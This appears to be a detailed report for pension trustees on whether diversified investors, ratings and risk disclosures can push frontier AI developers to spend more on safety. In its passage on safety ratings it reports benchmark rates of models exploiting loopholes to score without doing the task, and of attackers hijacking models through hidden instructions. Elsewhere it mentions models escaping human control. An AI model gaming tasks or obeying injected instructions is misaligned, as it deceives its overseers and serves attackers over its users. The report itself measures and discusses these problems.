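A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer has no other shares to protect, so financially he is concerned only with the damage an accident would do to the developer itself. If an accident would halve the developer's share price, a measure that costs 5% of the company's value is worthwhile for him only if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 10 percentage points. The fund would lose money on its other shares as well as from the same halving, so it needs a reduction of only 0.93 points.

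So they disagree about any measure between those two figures. A reduction of three points would cost the fund $100 million and save it an expected $324 million. For a founder with $50 billion in the company, the same measure would cost $2.5 billion and save $750 million. The fund and the founder can therefore want different things from the board even if they agree about how dangerous the model is.

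### The case against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors, and Mark Zuckerberg as controlling shareholder, asking a Delaware court to make directors favor the interests of diversified shareholders. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that wants investors to protect the whole market, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

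Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's equity, worth about $67.6 billion, but a majority of its votes. Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75% of the publicly traded shares. McRitchie alleged that Meta had pursued its own profit at the expense of the economy, for instance by leaving Instagram unchanged after its own research linked the app to mental health problems among teenagers. He started from the word "stockholders" in the rule that directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Because sensible stockholders diversify, he argued, directors must manage the company for people who own the whole market. If the court would not go that far, he proposed trying the rule only on companies large enough to affect the economy.

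The judge dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). He had to assume at that stage that McRitchie's factual claims were true, and he set aside Meta's reply that its share price had risen, since McRitchie's complaint was that it had risen at other companies' expense. The claim failed on the law because shareholders entrust directors with the capital they put into one company, and the directors' duty is to increase the long-term value of that capital. Delaware's Supreme Court had decided many cases on this basis, and a lower court could not depart from them.

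Laster was not persuaded that the law should change, either. He thought regulation was a better remedy for externalities than corporate law, partly because companies could avoid stricter Delaware law by incorporating in another state. He also noted that Delaware directors may not knowingly break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. A statute requiring independent tests of AI models would therefore bind a developer's directors much more firmly than the interests of diversified shareholders do.

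The ruling still leaves directors some choice. They can consider harm to the economy where it affects the company's own long-term value, and a company that everyone sees as dangerous is unlikely to prosper. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) goes further, arguing that the courts' deference to business decisions lets directors consider what diversified investors want. A company can also write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, or become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects. Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more room to pay for safety than Meta's do, although they don't have to balance these interests as a pension fund would.

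### Why the ruling does not settle what trustees owe

McRitchie lost because directors look after one company's capital. Trustees, by contrast, look after a whole fund, so a loss on any holding is a loss to their beneficiaries. Laster himself set aside two of the reports McRitchie relied on because they were written for investment funds and did not discuss directors' duties.

Rissman, a co-founder of the human rights group Rights CoLab, describes how a trustee's duties could conflict with those of a company's directors. The trustee concludes that the company's conduct threatens the whole portfolio, and that the company is too small a part of the fund for its own losses to matter. The directors conclude that changing course would reduce the value of the company's shares, so they refuse, and both sides are doing what the law requires. The trustee can then campaign against the directors' re-election,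 but Rissman doubts this would achieve much, since a board can decline the resignation of a director who loses the vote.

Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk satisfies ERISA's exclusive-purpose rule, because its aim is a better risk-adjusted return for plan members, and that pension managers who ignore it fall short of their objective. His reasoning supports a trustee who considers AI accidents, as long as the trustee counts only the damage to the fund's own holdings. It gives weaker support for a duty to act, because a trustee who can't estimate *L* can't show that acting would gain the fund more than it costs.

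Some American politicians want to rule this argument out. Rissman reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has written a model law for public pension funds that would not treat risks as material if they are mainly "systemic, general, or not investment-specific". A board bound by such a law could still consider lawsuits against the developer, but it would have trouble justifying a decision by the damage an accident might do to the other 98% of the fund.

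### How much of the harm investors would count

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2023) gives the most thorough critique of the theory in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*. "Portfolio primacy" is his name for maximising the value of a whole portfolio even at the expense of some companies in it. He examined whether the large index fund managers would use it to fight climate change, and found that they could influence too few companies, would bear too little of the harm, and would face conflicts between their clients.

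Shareholders have little influence over private companies, or over public ones with a powerful insider. Tallarita estimates that companies whose insiders own more than 5% of the shares make up two-thirds, by index weight, of 253 listed oil, gas and coal companies. Investors face a similar problem in frontier AI, where OpenAI is private and Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders. There are far fewer frontier developers than oil companies, so winning over one would matter more, but the rest could carry on as before.

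Diversified investors also bear only the harm that reaches the companies they own. Tallarita points out that index funds have no financial stake in what happens to consumers or very small firms. The funds are also heavily weighted towards rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenues of companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. This objection applies fully to AI. If a model disabled public hospitals, costing patients and taxpayers $500 billion and listed companies $20 billion, shareholders would bear less than 4% of the damage. A safety measure that satisfied every pension fund could therefore still be far too weak to protect the public.

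His point about time matters less for AI. Stock markets discount the future at 7% a year or more, while most experts would discount climate damage at between 1% and 3%. At 7%, a dollar of harm in 50 years counts as about three cents today, compared with 37 cents at 2%. An AI accident may come much sooner, and for harm in five years the figures are 71 cents and 91 cents.

Managers have weaker incentives than the funds they serve. Suppose a measure lowers the probability of an accident by two points, which is worth a net $96 million to the example fund. An index manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $48,000 a year from this client, and would have to use that money to pay people who understand AI safety. In a 2023 reply to Kahan and Rock, also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon accepts that present institutions and politics limit how deeply managers can engage with these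 risks. Trustees who care about AI safety risk can't assume their manager is already dealing with it.

The same manager may also run a technology fund with 30% of its money in the developer. Under the original assumptions, that fund would need a reduction of about 21 points to break even, so a measure that achieved a five-point reduction would help the pension fund and hurt the technology fund. The manager owes duties to the investors in both. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita (2023) concludes that portfolio primacy won't deliver ambitious social goals within existing fiduciary law because managers, directors and controlling shareholders face conflicts of this kind. A pension board with one fund and one set of members doesn't have the manager's conflict, but it will have to deal with that conflict whenever it asks the manager to act.

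### The danger of helping a cartel

Antitrust law creates a further difficulty that is not among Tallarita's three limits. An investor who owns several competitors can profit if they all produce less and charge more. Kahan and Rock call this the "dark side" of managing companies for diversified owners, in a passage that Laster quoted against McRitchie. A shareholder in Anthropic, Google and Microsoft who urged all of them to release models more slowly could be seeking safety, higher prices, or both.

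Gordon replies that each manager would make its own decisions, and that preventing an economy-wide disaster benefits consumers as well as shareholders. This is a good defence of a fund that decides on its own to support independent testing. It is weaker for investors who agree with one another to seek a joint slowdown, because the delay would certainly harm customers and might not make them safer.

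Friedman claims that his proposed compact among large asset owners carries "no antitrust risk". Members would send data on their AI exposure to a neutral non-profit, which would publish averages, much as American insurers have pooled their loss records since 1971. But members would also make their investments conditional on safety audits. The insurance comparison doesn't cover a joint refusal to invest, so trustees would need legal advice before signing.

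### Safety as a public good

In her commentary for CNA, Khomyn doubts that investors can solve the problem at all. She describes AI safety as a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so private companies supply too little of it. A developer that moves fast keeps the rewards but bears only a fraction of the harm if something goes wrong.

Khomyn thinks disclosure doesn't fix this, because it works only when investors can put a price on a risk and choose to avoid it. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors can't work out how much that should lower the share price, and they are no safer if they don't buy the shares. Diversification doesn't help much either. Savers usually hold bonds to offset falls in their shares, but five large technology companies issued 11% of new investment-grade American bonds in 2026,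 up from 2% in 2024. Khomyn's main concern here is that a slump in demand for AI would hit both markets together, but a serious accident could do the same.

She overstates when she writes that, without government standards, spending on safety will have negative returns. Some of it pays for itself by preventing lawsuits and delays, and under the break-even formula, a measure can lose money for the developer while making money for most of its shareholders. But those shareholders have no financial reason to pay to prevent harm that falls outside their portfolios, and a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them.

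This is why Khomyn calls for compulsory testing and liability rules. She says these will need international agreement because American and Chinese developers are racing each other. A diversified fund could support such rules for purely financial reasons. They would bind every developer, including private and founder-controlled ones, so a careful company would lose fewer customers to a careless one. Gordon suggests that asset managers press for regulation through a trade association. Rissman cautions that lobbying costs money and may fail, which could make pension trustees reluctant to pay for it.

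## Checking whether ratings change what a company pays for capital

Diversified shareholders can't rely on a developer's directors to protect the rest of their portfolios, but they might be able to raise a careless developer's cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require to fund a company. If a poor rating raised that cost, the developer would have a financial reason to be careful, even without a new law.

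If a rating moves prices, a trustee may consider it as a financial factor even if it is wrong. Suppose an agency misreads a contract and downgrades a company's bonds below the lowest grade that insurers' rules let them hold. The insurers sell and the price falls, so a pension fund that ignored the rating loses money even though the company is as sound as before. A rating that doesn't affect prices gives investors little influence over the company, but it may still help them foresee an accident. It would then be especially useful because the price would not yet reflect the danger.

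### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Agencies often downgrade companies after bad news, so if bond prices then fall, it is hard to tell whether the downgrade or the news caused the drop. To separate the two, researchers need a case in which the rating changed but the company's ability to repay did not.

Moody's created a test of this in 1982, when it divided its letter grades into finer steps, so that an A bond became A1, A2 or A3. It changed all the grades at once, without warning, and not in response to any change in the companies' risks. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that a company's debt gained value if its new grade was better than investors expected and lost value if the grade was worse. Its shares moved the opposite way, and the company's total value did not change.

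The share price movement makes sense because shareholders keep whatever is left after the company pays its lenders. If a company turns out to be riskier than investors thought, lenders face more of the bad outcomes, while shareholders still take all the gains from the good ones. Option prices supported this explanation because they implied that the shares would be more volatile after a disappointing rating. A trustee who owns only a developer's shares therefore can't assume that a poor credit rating will make those shares less valuable.

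By 1982 many investors had to follow regulations or mandates based on ratings, so prices could have moved even if the new grades contained no new information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) avoided this problem by studying 1909, when John Moody published the first letter grades for railroad bonds. No regulation referred to the grades, and Moody earned his money by selling the book that contained them to investors. The study compared bonds with the same grade, some of which investors had previously priced as safer than the grade implied. After publication, the yields on those bonds rose by 14 to 26 basis points (0.14 to 0.26 percentage points) relative to the others. A company borrowing $1 billion at the higher yields would pay an extra $1.4–2.6 million a year.

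Moody based his grades mostly on public information, much of which he had already printed in his manuals. Bernstein and his co-authors suggest that simple letter grades helped less expert investors understand it. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for rated bonds, a sign that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed. Yields barely rose for railroads with leading bankers on their boards, perhaps because investors already had a reason to trust them.

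### ESG ratings

An ESG rating scores a company's exposure to ESG issues or its conduct on them. Investors can eventually check a credit rating against whether the borrower repaid, but no single event would show that an ESG rating was right. *ESG Ratings Management*, by Cornaggia and Cornaggia, cites Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) as finding that these ratings often disagree. Disagreement limits the pressure that ratings put on a company, because a fund that follows one rater may buy the shares that a fund following another has sold.

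Providers may also revise old ratings. In slides about his research, Florian Berg shows one company with three different rating histories in three downloads of the Refinitiv database. The newer the download, the more closely the ratings matched share returns. A researcher using the latest download could therefore find a profitable pattern that no investor could have traded on at the time.

Fund managers have a commercial reason to care about ratings because savers care about them. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman found that after the research firm Morningstar began grading mutual funds on sustainability in 2016, money flowed into the funds with the top grade and out of those with the lowest. Such flows affect a company's cost of capital only if the funds that gain money own noticeably different shares from the funds that lose it.

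The best evidence on companies themselves comes from *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, by Berg, Heeb and Kölbel. Of five major ESG ratings, only MSCI's explained what American funds with an ESG mandate owned. After MSCI downgraded a company, these funds gradually reduced their holdings for up to two years. The company's shares returned 2.37% less than expected in the year after the downgrade. Upgrades had a weaker, positive effect. An earlier version, which FaithInvest summarised, covered nearly 4,000 American companies and more than 4,500 rating changes between 2013 and 2020. It found that ESG funds' ownership was 13.1% lower two years after a downgrade.

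The researchers concluded from the slow response that managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their mandates rather than to learn about companies. If so, a trustee who expects MSCI to downgrade the developer has a financial reason to act even if she thinks MSCI is mistaken. A fall of 2.37% would cost the example fund about $47 million on its $2 billion stake.

The downgrade matters much less to the company. In a simple model, a share's price equals next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of payouts. If that gap is 3%, a 2.37% fall in price means investors require only about seven basis points more return a year. This fits Berg and colleagues' findings that there was no significant effect on capital spending and that companies changed their ESG practices only in governance.

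### When investors refuse to own a company

Some investors go further than following a rating and exclude whole groups of companies. When they sell their shares in these companies, buyers may want a lower price. A lower price means a higher expected return for the buyer and a higher cost of capital for the company, which may then drop projects that are no longer profitable. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated the size of this effect from the proportion of money held by investors who exclude the companies, the proportion of the market they exclude, and the correlation between returns on the excluded shares and returns on the rest.

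A standard portfolio model shows how these inputs combine. Let *g* be the proportion of money that excludes, *s* the excluded proportion of the market, ρ the correlation, and *M* the extra return that investors require from shares over safe bonds. If the excluded group is about as volatile as the whole market, the rise in its cost of capital is

*M* × *g*/(1 − *g*) × *s* × (1 − ρ²).

The remaining investors have to hold the shares that the others sold, which increases their holding of the excluded group by *s* × *g*/(1 − *g*) as a proportion of their wealth. They want a higher return for the added risk, but they can offset most of it by holding fewer similar shares that aren't excluded. The last term, 1 − ρ², is the fraction of the risk they can't offset.

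Berk and van Binsbergen put *g* at less than 2% in the United States and *s* at about a quarter, and found a very high correlation. They calculated that the cost of capital would rise by 0.44 basis points. The formula gives 0.41 basis points with 2% for *g*, 25% for *s*, and illustrative values of six percentage points for *M* and 0.93 for ρ. In the Stanford GSB interview *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, Berk said that even a trade group's much higher estimate of ESG money raised the result to only eight basis points. He and van Binsbergen think investors who exclude companies would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

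Investors can't replace a single AI developer's shares with similar ones as easily as they can replace a quarter of the stock market. If the developer's shares are *v* times as volatile as the market, the formula needs an extra factor of *v*². The table assumes that *v* is 3, that the developer makes up 2% of the market, and that its shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market.

| Proportion of money that excludes | Rise for a quarter of the market, in basis points | Rise for one AI developer, in basis points |
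|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 17 |
| 50% | 20 | 69 |
| 80% | 81 | 276 |

So excluding one volatile company raises its cost of capital more than excluding a broad industry raises that industry's, but the effect is still small unless a large proportion of investors take part. If 2% did, the developer would have to offer investors about $11 million more a year to raise $81.3 billion in new shares, as Anthropic did in its public offering, and that increase would hardly change its safety budget.

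Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies that entered or left the FTSE index tracked by the largest social index fund, and found little effect on share prices or the cost of capital. This finding seems to conflict with the 2.37% loss after an MSCI downgrade. But the two studies used different ratings, and a loss that shareholders would notice corresponds to a rise of only a few basis points in the company's cost of capital.

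Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) describes a 2019 study, "The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium", in which companies with lower ESG scores had higher expected returns. A fall of one standard deviation in ESG characteristics was associated with an extra 13 basis points a month, or nearly 1.6 percentage points a year, which is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. But investors may require a higher return from those companies because they are riskier in ways unrelated to exclusion. Berk and van Binsbergen's result is the better guide to what excluding a company would achieve, because they studied that question directly.

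Exclusion could also backfire if it did raise the cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changes with their financing costs. Cheaper capital made little difference to already clean companies, while more expensive capital made heavy polluters significantly worse. In the study's 2023 version, they explain that a 1% change in a heavy polluter's emissions matters far more than a 100% change at a typical clean company.

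The same thing might happen at an AI developer. Safety testing costs money now and prevents losses later, so a developer short of capital might cut it first. But training a larger model also costs money now, and the developer might delay that instead. Hartzmark and Shue studied pollution, so their results don't show which a developer would choose.

### Anthropic's credit rating

Lenders provide new money to a company, unlike people who trade its existing shares, so their terms can affect its costs directly. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports, based on documents obtained by the Financial Times, that Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) gave Anthropic a private rating of BB+ in June 2026. BB+ is the highest speculative, or "junk", rating, one step below the investment-grade ratings that many insurers and pension funds require.

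KBRA had limited information about Anthropic's finances. Anthropic gave it figures for revenue and adjusted operating income, and a forecast for the second quarter, but not free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or EBITDA (a common measure of operating profit). KBRA's analysts made their own assumptions and used a risk score in place of a full financial model. They also lacked detailed terms for up to $42 billion of notes that Anthropic might issue to pay for leased chips. Sources disagree about the outlook, which indicates where a rating may go next. 许 describes it as stable, while CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion* describes it as positive.

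The rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to finance chips. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, which paid 5.75%, while junior lenders relied on Anthropic and received about 8.5%. The higher rate adds about $121 million a year in interest. That figure doesn't measure the cost of the rating, because junior lenders would want more than guaranteed senior lenders whatever KBRA had decided. A second deal, worth $63 billion, included $18 billion of junior debt yielding more than 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. KBRA rated that debt BB+, and Morningstar DBRS, another agency, rated it BB.

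Moody's, S&P and Fitch matter more, because more investors' rules refer to their ratings. Banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied the three agencies for investment-grade ratings, according to the Financial Times report cited in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. By late November 2026, the lobbying looked unlikely to succeed soon. Bond fund managers expected all three agencies to give a double-B rating, which is below investment grade, Hindustan Times (2026) reported, and Blackstone had told investors to expect the same after guidance from major agencies. Earlier forecasts were that Anthropic would reach investment grade by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company hoped to get there eventually.

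Anthropic would pay less interest on its main bank loan if it had a better credit rating. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) describes the loan as a five-year, $15 billion credit line. The interest rate is a benchmark plus a margin, which is 0.75 percentage points if Anthropic has an A rating and 1.25 points if it has BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If Anthropic drew the whole $15 billion, the difference would be $75 million a year. The banks would also release their guarantees and claims on its assets if two of the three large agencies rated it investment grade.

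A cost of $75 million a year is small for a company with quarterly revenue of about $17 billion. Even if rating agencies took safety into account, this loan alone would not persuade Anthropic to delay a model. But the company plans to raise much more money, and a difference of half a percentage point in the interest rate on $100 billion of debt would cost $500 million a year. At that scale, a safety measure that improved its rating could pay for itself even if it prevented no accidents.

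### Whether the agencies consider safety

The published accounts of KBRA's decision give only financial grounds (revenue, operating income and missing cash-flow data) and don't mention the behaviour of Anthropic's models. Because the rating was private, the risk score could have included a judgment about safety without this becoming public.

Investors' reasons for expecting a junk rating from the larger agencies are also financial, mainly Anthropic's spending commitments of about $900 billion. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that the rating would depend on the timing of these commitments, Anthropic's short history, and its circular relationships with suppliers. GlobalCapital asked how agencies would apply their ESG standards to AI companies, but its question was about fossil fuels and lost jobs rather than safety.

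An agency could still take safety into account through cash flow. Anthropic must pay nearly $70 billion in the next 12 months, about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If a government banned sales of all its models after an accident, the roughly $107 billion the company raised in its listing and private share sale would cover about a year and a half of payments at that rate, ignoring its other cash and costs. A three-month ban would not bankrupt it, but a long one might. A careful lender would want to know how likely a long ban is, even if the agency's report never used the word "safety".

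Oracle's downgrade by S&P shows how dependence on an AI developer can affect a company's credit rating. Oracle builds data centres and rents computing power to OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts. S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB− and called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. S&P now expects Oracle's capital spending to reach $95 billion by 2027, up from an earlier estimate of $60 billion, with the revenue to follow years later. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle might be unable to find other customers for its data centres, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of their spare capacity themselves.

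The reported reasons for Oracle's downgrade are its spending and its reliance on one customer, OpenAI, rather than OpenAI's safety record. But that reliance could also hurt Oracle's lenders if a safety failure stopped OpenAI from paying its bills. A pension fund that holds Oracle bonds could then lose money even if it owns no shares in OpenAI.

Agencies can also be too lenient. Since the 1970s, companies that issue bonds have usually paid for their own ratings, and Bernstein and his co-authors cite extensive research showing that this distorted many ratings. GlobalCapital compares the pressure to approve AI borrowers with the years before 2008, when agencies gave high grades to bonds backed by poor mortgages. A trustee therefore shouldn't take an investment-grade rating as proof that someone has examined a developer's safety.

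### AI safety ratings

Some organisations grade developers' safety directly. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

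The institute's staff collect public documents, test results and news reports, and send each company a survey. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

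| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

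The institute published these grades in July 2026, and they were still its latest at the start of December. They use evidence only up to 3 June, so they don't reflect OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face or the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July. An investor using them also needs to consider at least six months of later news.

The grades also measure more than financial risk. A company scores higher if it answers the institute's survey, or endorses a call to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither has an obvious link to investors' returns. The experts also consider military work, which might raise a developer's profits. The index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies, and a trustee who used the overall grade to measure investment risk would mix financial factors with other aims. The grades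 for risk assessment and governance are closer to what a trustee needs, but they rely heavily on what companies choose to publish and on companies' own statements, which the institute says it can't independently verify. The institute can't assess spending on protecting models from theft, for example, because companies rarely disclose it.

Other raters test the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures whether attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best,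 with attackers succeeding at most 2.5% of the time. Google's models were among the best or the worst depending on the test, which a single letter grade for the whole company doesn't show.

Companies with better safety grades can also have worse credit ratings. Anthropic has the best safety grade of the nine companies but a junk credit rating. SpaceX, which owns xAI, received investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies in June, a month before xAI received an F for safety. A subsidiary's failing safety grade need not keep its parent company out of the investment-grade market, but the comparison doesn't show that lenders ignore safety, because SpaceX also has a satellite business and had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities.

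The research on credit and ESG ratings applies to safety grades only by analogy. Moody's 1909 book is a reason for some hope, because its simple letter grades moved prices though they were based largely on public information, and the safety index might do the same. But bond investors already wanted to know who would repay them, which is what Moody's graded. The ESG evidence suggests that safety grades would have more effect if large funds' mandates referred to them, as some mandates refer to MSCI's ratings.

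Measuring any effect on share prices would be difficult. Suppose a downgrade lowers returns by 2.37% over the following year, as with MSCI's ratings, and that developers' shares typically move 40% a year for unrelated reasons. A researcher would need about 1,100 independent grade changes to distinguish the effect from chance with reasonable confidence. Five companies' grades changed between the two latest editions of the safety index, and the institute publishes two editions a year. At that rate, collecting enough changes would take more than a century even if every company had listed shares, and several do not. A trustee can still use the grades now to choose questions for a developer, such as why its governance score fell or who can stop a release.

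## Checking whether risk disclosures change what a company pays for capital

Safety grades depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. A listed company has less choice, because American securities rules require it to describe its main risks in its annual reports and in its prospectus, the document it issues before first selling shares to the public. If investors demand a higher return after reading a frank warning, the developer has a financial reason to be safer, but also to say as little as it legally can. If a frank warning reassures investors enough that they accept a lower return, the developer has a financial reason to be frank.

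### Two opposing effects

Lambert, Leuz and Verrecchia (2007) set out the standard theory in *Accounting Information, Disclosure, and the Cost of Capital*. Investors in their model own many companies, so they care about how a company's payoff moves with everyone else's. Over a single year, a simple version of the share price is

price = (*E* − *D*) / (1 + *r*),

where *E* is the payoff investors expect, *D* is a discount for the risk that diversification can't remove, and *r* is the interest rate on safe bonds. The return that investors require is *E* divided by the price, minus one.

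Suppose the company publishes a figure equal to its true future payoff plus some random error. Investors become surer of the payoff, and *D* shrinks to a fraction of its old size:

error variance / (payoff variance + error variance).

The more precise the disclosure, the smaller the fraction. *D* shrinks even if the news is bad, because investors are less uncertain either way.

The model assumes that investors already know how large the company's risks are. But investors can learn from a warning that an accident is more likely than they thought, which lowers *E*, or that it would hurt the whole market, which raises *D*. The table shows each case for a hypothetical company with an expected payoff of $110, a risk discount of $6 and a safe interest rate of 4%.

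| What investors learn | Expected payoff | Risk discount | Price | Required return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $110 | $6.00 | $100.00 | 10.0% |
| The payoff is less uncertain | $110 | $4.50 | $101.44 | 8.4% |
| The expected payoff is lower | $99 | $6.00 | $89.42 | 10.7% |
| It is both lower and less uncertain | $99 | $4.50 | $90.87 | 9.0% |
| An accident would hurt the whole market | $110 | $9.00 | $97.12 | 13.3% |

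If the payoff turns out lower but less uncertain, the price falls by 9% while the required return also falls. So a drop in the share price after a disclosure doesn't prove that investors want a higher return, although a company selling new shares at the lower price still raises less money. The case where the risk affects the whole market matters most for a frontier developer, since a severe AI accident could damage companies that never did business with the developer.

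### Studies of risk-factor text

Companies have had to include risk factors in their annual reports since December 2005. Critics expected lawyers to fill the new section with boilerplate. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested this by counting keywords of five types: financial, legal, tax, other market-wide risks and other company-specific risks. Companies that already looked riskier wrote more, and they wrote more about the kind of risk they faced.

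Campbell and colleagues found signs of both effects. Shares of companies that disclosed more risk were more volatile, moved more closely with the market, and fell in price when the filing appeared. But the gap between their buying and selling prices narrowed, as it had for the railroad bonds that Moody graded in 1909.

Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual risk disclosures and investors' risk perceptions*, counted the sentences about risk in annual reports filed between 1994 and 2007. They compared each company with itself a year earlier, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the result. When a company added such sentences, its shares became more volatile, trading rose, and analysts revised their forecasts in more varied directions. These associations were weaker when the company's disclosures departed from those of its industry, which Kravet and Muslu took as support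 for the complaint that risk disclosures are boilerplate.

The content of a warning matters more than its length. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu measured specificity by using software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in a filing's risk-factor section and dividing the total by the section's length. Markets reacted more strongly to filings with more specific risk factors, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. On this measure, "our models may cause harm" scores zero, while a statement that a malicious package ran on 15 systems in one hour scores well.

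All three studies found associations, but companies decide what to disclose and usually write more after something has gone wrong, so the trouble itself, rather than the disclosure, may have moved the price. Volatility and trading volume also measure how uncertain investors feel, which doesn't directly show what they charge for capital.

### Cybersecurity, the closest parallel

In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) scored companies by how closely the cybersecurity wording in their risk factors resembled that of companies that had suffered major cyberattacks. The scores, which covered 2007 to 2018, predicted which companies would be attacked later. Shares in companies with high scores beat the others by up to 8.3% a year on average, but did badly when concern about cyberattacks was high.

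Investors who demand payment for bearing a risk would produce this pattern. They pay less for exposed companies, earn more in quiet years and lose in bad ones. If the same were true of the developer in the example, the fund's $2 billion stake might earn up to an extra $166 million a year. A board that sold after reading the warnings would give up that income, so it would need to believe the danger was worse than the price implied.

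Cybersecurity is a better parallel for AI safety than most, because both involve hidden weaknesses in software and several of the AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins. But Florackis and colleagues could check their scores against many real attacks, which nobody can yet do for AI models that escape human control. Technology companies also tend to score high, so a strong decade for technology shares may have made the scores look more closely tied to returns than they are, even though the researchers controlled for other explanations of returns.

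### The dispute over carbon

Research on carbon emissions shows how fragile such findings can be. In *Do investors care about carbon risk?*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) studied American companies from 2005 to 2017 and found that shares of companies with higher emissions had higher returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's direct emissions was associated with an annual return about 1.8 percentage points higher, which they interpreted as compensation for the risk that governments will restrict carbon emissions.

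Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024) replied in *Are carbon emissions associated with stock returns?* that the link between emissions and returns depends on how one measures emissions. Many companies don't disclose their emissions, so data vendors estimate them, largely from the company's size and industry. The link disappeared when Aswani and colleagues used only emissions that companies had disclosed, or divided emissions by sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk defend using total emissions, because governments have to cut the total rather than emissions per dollar of sales.

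Shaojun Zhang raised a different problem in *Carbon Returns Across the Globe* (2025). Emissions rise with sales, and investors learn the emissions figures only after a long delay. A researcher who compares this year's emissions with this year's returns is therefore partly measuring the effect of good sales that investors did not yet know about. After accounting for the delay, Zhang found that high emitters in the United States had lower returns than low emitters in recent years.

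The critics have the stronger argument, and similar research on AI companies could easily have the same flaws. If a data vendor estimated safety risk for developers that publish nothing, it would probably use their size and computing power. The fastest-growing companies would then look the most dangerous, and their shares might do well simply because they were growing.

### AI warnings in annual reports

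The share of American companies that mentioned AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), which examined more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies. Companies wrote most often about lawsuits and competition, and many of the passages were generic or left out what the company was doing about the problem. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

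Generic passages like these should hardly move prices, judging by Hope, Hu and Lu's evidence. The warnings are also less useful because nearly all companies print them, so investors can't use them to tell companies apart. Most of these companies use AI models but don't build them, so their disclosures reveal little about what investors charge a frontier developer for capital.

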